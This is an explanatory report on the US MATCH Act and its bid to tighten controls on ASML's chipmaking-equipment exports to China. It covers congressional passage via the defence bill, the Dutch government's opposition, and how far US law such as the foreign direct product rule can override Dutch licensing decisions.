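The bill gives the administration little room to excuse an ally. The Commerce Secretary could extend the deadline once, with the agreement of the departments of State, Defense and Energy, but only if the ally was already taking verifiable steps to comply, and could not use the extension to accept weaker controls. If an ally complied, Washington could lift its own measures, but it would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its controls, "including through licensing administration policies or practices". The Dutch government could therefore trigger the measures again by granting too many licences, even if its rules stayed the same. The committee version of the bill would expire after five years.

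### From the committee to the defence bill

Few bills of this kind pass on their own, so the sponsors tried to attach theirs to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-July, senior senators had agreed to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips in the Senate's version, according to a news item reproduced by Senator Jim Banks's office (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

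The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July. In late August, before the two chambers had agreed on a final text, three conservative groups wrote to House leaders asking them to include the three measures in it. According to Chalfant (2026), in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, the measures had been attached to the Senate's version.

Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the chip measures for the defense bill on 3 December, removing the last obstacle among congressional leaders. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called this a significant endorsement and the first sign of his support. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures.

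The version Faisal describes gives allies 150 days, as the original bill did, and requires American permission for servicing, as the committee's version did. If the president signed it on 31 December, the Netherlands would have until 30 May 2027. Under the committee's timetable, it would have had until late August, or late October with the extension.

The leaders' agreement is not yet law. In 2025 the Gain AI Act, a measure to restrict AI chip sales, was dropped from the defence package after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing.

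### The White House's position

The Trump administration has been less clear about the bill than Congress has. In mid-July it had not taken a public position. By late August, Chalfant reported that the White House and the tech industry opposed all three measures. Neither Faisal nor the Dutch press coverage from early December mentions any change in the White House's position.

The administration has an institutional reason to oppose the MATCH Act, whatever it thinks of selling machines to China. It can now tighten or loosen most export controls by changing its own regulations, and can trade them in negotiations with Beijing. ChinaTalk points out that once the Act was law, no president could undo its controls alone. If the final defence package includes the bill, Trump could stop it only by vetoing the whole package. The House version authorises about $1.15 trillion, according to Ripon Advance's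 *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

### The case for the bill and ASML's reply

The sponsors mainly argue that the present rules have gaps. A Chinese company can buy a machine for a plant that makes older chips and later move it to one that makes advanced chips. Broadband Breakfast reports that the sponsors want to prevent this by applying the controls to companies and their affiliates as well as to individual plants. A nationwide ban on immersion machines would go further, since no one would have to check where each machine ended up.

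Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that "without these tools, China can't make their own chips," and that this would probably remain true for years. The claim is too strong for chips in general, because China can make older ones on dry DUV machines, but it is plausible for advanced chips. Tom's Hardware notes that China has no domestic equivalent of ASML's immersion machines in volume production.

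The other argument is about fairness to American companies, which have lost Chinese sales and servicing work under rules that their foreign competitors did not face. The committee text lists "a level global playing field" among its aims. It also forbids extending the deadline if that would harm American companies' technology leadership relative to allied ones. Because that clause protects an industry, it gives the Dutch some grounds for their old suspicion that commercial motives play a part.

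ASML has called the bill a bad idea and says a ban would defeat its own purpose by speeding up the development of Chinese equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese report based on the trade paper Digitimes. ASML's earnings in China give it a reason to say this regardless, but the mechanism is real. A Chinese toolmaker such as SMEE now has to persuade customers to buy a worse machine than ASML's, and after a ban those customers would have no alternative.

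Mast and ASML are partly talking about different periods. Mast's claim is about the next few years, when Chinese plants would lack machines and ASML's rivals would still be learning, while ASML's claim is about the years after that. Which effect matters more depends on how long China would take to build a reliable immersion machine and how much the United States would gain from the delay. China was already spending heavily on its own equipment before the bill, so only the extra speed the bill would add to that effort counts against it.

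### The money at stake

China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. Faisal reports that ASML has told investors to expect about 20% in 2026. In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing *Financieele Dagblad*, reported that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk.

JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% around the start of December because it expected Chinese demand for the less advanced machines to dry up if the Match Act took effect (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). If China would otherwise have stayed near 20% of revenue, the cut implies that ASML would keep about half of its Chinese revenue or could replace that half elsewhere.

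### The Dutch response

The Dutch government first tried to show that it was a reliable partner. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI and reduce reliance on Chinese technology. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia are also members. Darroch writes that the government hoped membership would persuade Congress that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary.

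The Dutch government was lobbying against the bill at the same time. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma held talks in Washington that month, the second visit by Dutch ministers in a short period. He came away mainly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Although the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, the bill still went into the Senate's defence package a few weeks later.

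The Dutch government hardened its tone in November as the vote approached. It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerdsma said that month that talks with the Americans were going well, but on 26 November he gave parliament one of the government's strongest warnings yet to Washington, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026). Members of parliament backed him and then wrote to Congress. They warned that Washington could undermine the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

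Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the restrictions "extremely unwise" on 2 December, beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris. Two days later he announced that the cabinet would also write to Congress. According to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026), he called the bill unnecessary given existing rules and agreements, and said that several European countries had offered solidarity and that Europe should decide its own economic future.

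That support had not yet led to a specific countermeasure. DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML* reports that the cabinet took its case to Brussels and that some Dutch members of parliament wanted European measures to protect the company. The EU has a 2023 law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, that allows it to respond with tariffs or limits on public contracts when another country uses trade restrictions to force a policy change on a member state. Using it would require a qualified majority of EU governments to agree that coercion had taken place. Some may be reluctant to start a trade dispute with the United States over a Dutch company's sales to China.

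On 7 December, Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar so that he could spend two days in Washington later that week, asking the administration and members of Congress to change the bill. "The Netherlands cannot accept this law coming into effect," he said. Congress was due to vote before the end of the month, while Republicans still had a majority in both houses.

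## Can the United States control ASML's exports without Dutch consent?

The United States could probably block many of ASML's sales to China even if the Dutch government licensed them. ASML's machines contain American lasers and computer chips, and the United States claims legal control over foreign products that contain such parts, though it cannot make the Netherlands license a sale. It has mostly held back from blocking sales because it wants Dutch cooperation and because American chipmakers need ASML.

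### American parts

The most important American part of a DUV machine is its light source, a laser. Cymer, a San Diego company founded in 1986 that ASML bought in 2013, makes and services these lasers (ASML, *Cymer*). Its research department and factory share a site (ASML, *San Diego at a glance*).

Washington could use such parts to claim control over the finished machine, as it did with the zero threshold of October 2023. Or it could restrict the export of the lasers from California, which would not require a claim over foreign goods. Blocking all laser exports would also stop ASML from making machines for Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so officials would more likely license the lasers on condition that ASML kept them out of machines for China.

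American parts also give Washington some control over ASML machines already in China. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, says these machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. It suggests that if talks with The Hague failed, the president could bar the use of American components and software in that maintenance.

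The harm to Washington would come later, as ASML looked for suppliers elsewhere. Supplying an essential part also doesn't by itself give a country control. Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company, is the only supplier of ASML's lenses and mirrors. If Zeiss ended the relationship, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business", according to the *Strategic report* in its 2025 annual report. But Germany has no rule like the American one that would let it claim jurisdiction over the finished machine because of the lenses inside.

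### American software and technology

The foreign direct product rule covers more machines than any rule about parts, because it can apply when American technology is used anywhere in a machine's production. Tom's Hardware notes that nearly every advanced chipmaking tool depends on some American intellectual property, for example in design software or measuring systems.

ASML could in principle buy its lasers from another country, but it would have much more trouble finding computer chips made without American equipment. This makes the rule Washington's strongest legal instrument, and the one that allies resent most. Fedasiuk and Torres favour much tighter controls, yet they call its use against Dutch machines a "last resort". They expect their proposals to cause "deep diplomatic friction" with the Netherlands and say that China would probably retaliate.

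American technology rules also affect ASML's workforce. The company needs US licences before foreign nationals can work on projects involving controlled American items, and it reports that the licences have become much harder to get. This could slow ASML's research but would not stop shipments to China.

### American staff

The October 2022 rules restricted people as well as goods. From 12 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation required "US persons" to have a licence to support the development or production of certain chips in China. The Spokesman-Review explained that the term covers American companies, as well as citizens and green-card holders even when they work in factories abroad. An American engineer in the Netherlands could therefore need a US licence to help a Chinese customer with an entirely Dutch machine.

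ASML's American management reacted at once, telling staff in an internal email to stop "servicing, shipping or providing support" to any customer in China until further notice. The email was circulating on social media by 12 October. The instruction applied to everyone employed in the United States, including foreign nationals living there, according to a Bloomberg report republished by TechCentral. Monique Mols, ASML's head of corporate communications, confirmed that the email was genuine and called the step a precaution. eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel* names the senders as Yu Cao and David Kim and adds that the company was still working out which Chinese plants the rules affected.

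The American rule covered only certain plants, but ASML stopped its American staff from working for any of its Chinese customers until it knew which plants were covered. A company with so much business in the United States is unlikely to test how far an American rule extends.

The direct effect on exports was small, though. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, said the company could keep shipping its less advanced machines to China from Europe. Its Dutch engineers could also keep servicing them. In October 2023, BIS exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in allied countries. ASML still lists limits on support by US persons among its restrictions, and its American subsidiaries count as US persons.

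Restrictions on staff therefore work best against companies that cannot replace their American employees. If Washington tightened them again, ASML could move the work to other employees, and some of the harm would fall on American engineers.

### The American market

ASML sells much more in Asia than in the United States. Customers in China accounted for 29.1% of its sales in 2025, those in Taiwan for 25.5% and those in South Korea for 25.0%. That leaves 20.4% for the rest of the world, including the United States. The indirect American share is larger, because Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers use ASML's machines to make chips for American companies.

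Growth in the United States can make restrictions on China easier for ASML to accept. In January 2023, analysts thought new American chip plants could help make up for lost Chinese sales, according to Fortune (2023). Amit Harchandani of Citi told the magazine that a ban on the most advanced DUV machines would not "meaningfully alter" ASML's long-term growth.

Washington would find it much harder to threaten ASML's access to the American market. It would have to tax ASML's machines or keep them out, and American chip plants would suffer first. ASML warns that tariffs raise its customers' costs. No other company sells EUV machines, and Fedasiuk and Torres put ASML's share of immersion machine shipments at 90%. Restricting market access is the least useful form of US pressure because the United States is trying to expand domestic production of advanced chips.

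### The threat of July 2024

In mid-July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration was considering using the foreign direct product rule against ASML and Tokyo Electron. Allies saw this as "draconian", according to Semafor's *US weighs stricter controls on Chinese semiconductors* (2024). Quartz wrote that American officials were reportedly telling the Dutch and Japanese governments that they might use the rule unless both tightened their own controls. According to van Gerven, the main complaint was that the two companies still serviced equipment in certain advanced Chinese plants. These accounts all rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, but they are consistent with the request about servicing that American officials had made in April.

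An opinion article in Defense Opinion gives a hostile explanation of the threat, in which the Netherlands and Japan each gave Washington "one thin slice of the salami" in 2023 and then refused to give more, so the Commerce Department was turning to a stronger measure. This describes the dispute over servicing fairly, but it is less fair to the Dutch controls of 2023, which covered the best immersion machines ASML made.

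The threat had receded two weeks after the first reports. On 31 July, Freifeld's *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China to exempt*, published by Reuters, described a draft rule based on two unnamed sources. The rule would bar exports from many countries to about half a dozen advanced Chinese plants but exempt the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. ASML's shares rose 6.5% that morning.

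James Lewis of CSIS told Freifeld that Washington was using the rule cautiously because it made allies "very uneasy". "There's only so far you can push this without people jumping off the ship," he said. He also called the exemption a "temporary pass" and the rule a promise that the Americans would keep coming back.

The Dutch government moved towards tighter controls in the following weeks. In August it reportedly planned to let some servicing licences expire, and in September it added two older immersion models to its control list. The threat may have contributed to both steps, but the United States did not get what it had asked for, since ASML continued its servicing in China. The draft exemption came before either step, so it cannot have been a reward for them.

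### The rule of December 2024

On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a final rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, which created two new versions of the foreign direct product rule. One covers listed advanced chipmaking equipment sent anywhere in China or to other countries under an American arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of equipment, but only in transactions involving companies that BIS has marked on its Entity List, a register of restricted foreign organisations.

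Both versions can apply because of a single computer chip. BIS found American tools so common in chip plants that it presumes any given chip was made with at least one of them. An exporter whose machine contains a chip must therefore treat the chip as a warning sign and investigate before shipping. BIS also set the de minimis threshold at zero for equipment that contains an American chip and falls under either version. In 2018 the Commerce Department audited an entire EUV machine and found too little American content to claim jurisdiction over it, but under the new approach a component worth a few dollars could be enough.

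The exemption kept ASML largely outside these rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) lists 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany. Companies exporting from them generally need no American licence under the new rules, unless their headquarters or parent company is in China or another embargoed country. South Korea, which the July draft would have exempted, is not on the list. It can still avoid most of the requirements, but it must have equivalent controls to be exempt for the advanced equipment on the China-wide list.

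Under the exemption, the Dutch government decides whether ASML may ship from the Netherlands to the Chinese plants that Washington singled out. A toolmaker in Singapore would need Washington's permission to sell to the same plants. Euronews (2024) reported that ASML said at the time that its immersion machines "could also be affected" if the Dutch authorities made a similar security assessment. The Dutch foreign ministry said it shared American concerns, but that every country makes its own assessment.

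The exemption has gaps. ASML would need an American licence to ship an NXT:1980i to one of the marked Chinese companies from outside the group of close American allies, for example from Taiwan, where it has two plants. An ASML company in China would also need a licence to transfer such a machine to a marked company there, but not to move one from a warehouse to the plant that had ordered it.

The exemption does not require the Netherlands to keep any particular control in return. BIS justified the list of exempt countries by saying that their governments belong to export control arrangements such as Wassenaar and have the "authority to control" the key equipment, but it did not make the exemption depend on how they use that authority. Under the separate rule for the NXT:1970i and 1980i, the American claim would return if the Dutch took those models off their own control list.

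In practice, the Dutch still have to keep Washington reasonably satisfied, because BIS wrote the list of exempt countries without asking Congress and can remove a country the same way. The MATCH Act would go further by requiring officials to act if Dutch controls fell short.

### Why Washington still needs the Dutch

The American powers described so far can only stop a sale. Even if the United States approved one, Dutch law would still require ASML to get the Dutch government's permission before shipping a machine on the Dutch export control list. CSIS has translated the list into English.

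The Dutch government has used this position to delay and narrow American requests. It left ASML's EUV application unanswered instead of announcing a refusal, restricted only the newest immersion models in 2023, and has not ended servicing. Gregory Allen and Emily Benson of CSIS argued in early 2023 that the United States held strong points of control over Chinese chipmaking but that the Dutch and Japanese ones were "even stronger". This is still true of the technology, because nobody can replace ASML, but American law can also restrict the exports on the basis of the American components inside Dutch machines.

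The Netherlands also has its own security reasons for restricting sales. When it added the two older models in September 2024, it said such equipment could help make chips with "advanced military applications" (Export Compliance Daily, *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls; ASML Expects No Impact*, 2024). The AIVD, the Dutch civilian intelligence service, called China the greatest threat to Dutch economic security in its annual report for 2022. ASML disclosed in February 2023 that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology, and it again acknowledged thefts by outsiders and staff in its latest annual report.

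Given these concerns, the Dutch would probably control some exports without American pressure, but the concerns do not explain the exact controls they chose. Theft is a stronger reason to guard designs and software than to refuse to sell a finished machine, although the parts in China's EUV prototype suggest that technology can leak through machines too. The only intelligence publicly linked to a decision on a particular ASML sale is the report that American officials gave Rutte in 2019.

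In *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, Sanne van der Lugt (2024) attributes the Dutch decisions mainly to coercion, arguing that Washington pressed the Dutch into their 2023 controls and then overruled them four months later with the zero threshold. Washington did overrule the Dutch on the two models concerned, though only for sales to advanced plants. Coercion is harder to establish, since the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the cabinet did not oppose the American measure. Van der Lugt also writes that Washington made its support for Ukraine part of the negotiations, but gives no source.

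When the Netherlands listed those models itself, Sterling described the move as "effectively retaking oversight" from the United States. That description fits the licensing procedure better than the choice of machines, which the United States made.

American officials have reasons to want Dutch consent. When the December 2024 rule came out, the US commerce secretary said, "We need our allies on board with our controls," to make the controls as comprehensive and effective as possible. Dutch officials see the export licence applications, and Dutch customs officers see the machines leave. An unwilling Dutch government could do the minimum when reviewing applications and checking shipments, and the United States would have to find out by other means what ASML was shipping.

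The Dutch also have some protection because Intel and other companies with plants in the United States need ASML's machines and the engineers who maintain them. If Washington held back lasers and The Hague held back machines, both countries would suffer badly, so neither can easily threaten such a dispute. Sjoerdsma has nevertheless taken a firm line on the MATCH Act. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," he told parliament in November 2026, according to *Roundup* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua.

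### Three tests of Dutch control

When Washington has relied on persuasion, the Netherlands has allowed sales that American officials opposed. In 2023 it licensed more deliveries to China than they had expected, although it later revoked part of one licence. But when Washington used its own law, ASML complied with the American licence requirement for the NXT:1970i and 1980i, even while Dutch rules required no licence for either model. The Dutch government did not tell the company to ignore the American rule, and there is no public case of it licensing a sale that American law prohibited.

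The Netherlands could easily block a sale that Washington wants, legally speaking, because no American rule can force a Dutch official to sign a licence. It could, for example, refuse to license a machine for a South Korean company's plant in China, which faces more lenient American rules than a Chinese-owned plant. The Dutch licence requirement for immersion machines formally applies even to exports to the United States. No such refusal is publicly known. Blocking a machine for an American plant would lose ASML sales and could prompt Washington to restrict the lasers.

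The Netherlands can also attach its own conditions, and has done so in a limited way. It restricted one licence to shipments made in 2023, and its controls on the two older models apply to ordinary chip plants, which the American rule had not covered. Neither measure let ASML do something that the United States wanted to prevent. A real test of Dutch independence would be a compromise that the United States disliked, such as letting ASML service a machine for as long as inspectors could confirm that the plant made only older chips. Most licence terms are secret, but nothing published shows that the Dutch government has tried such a compromise.
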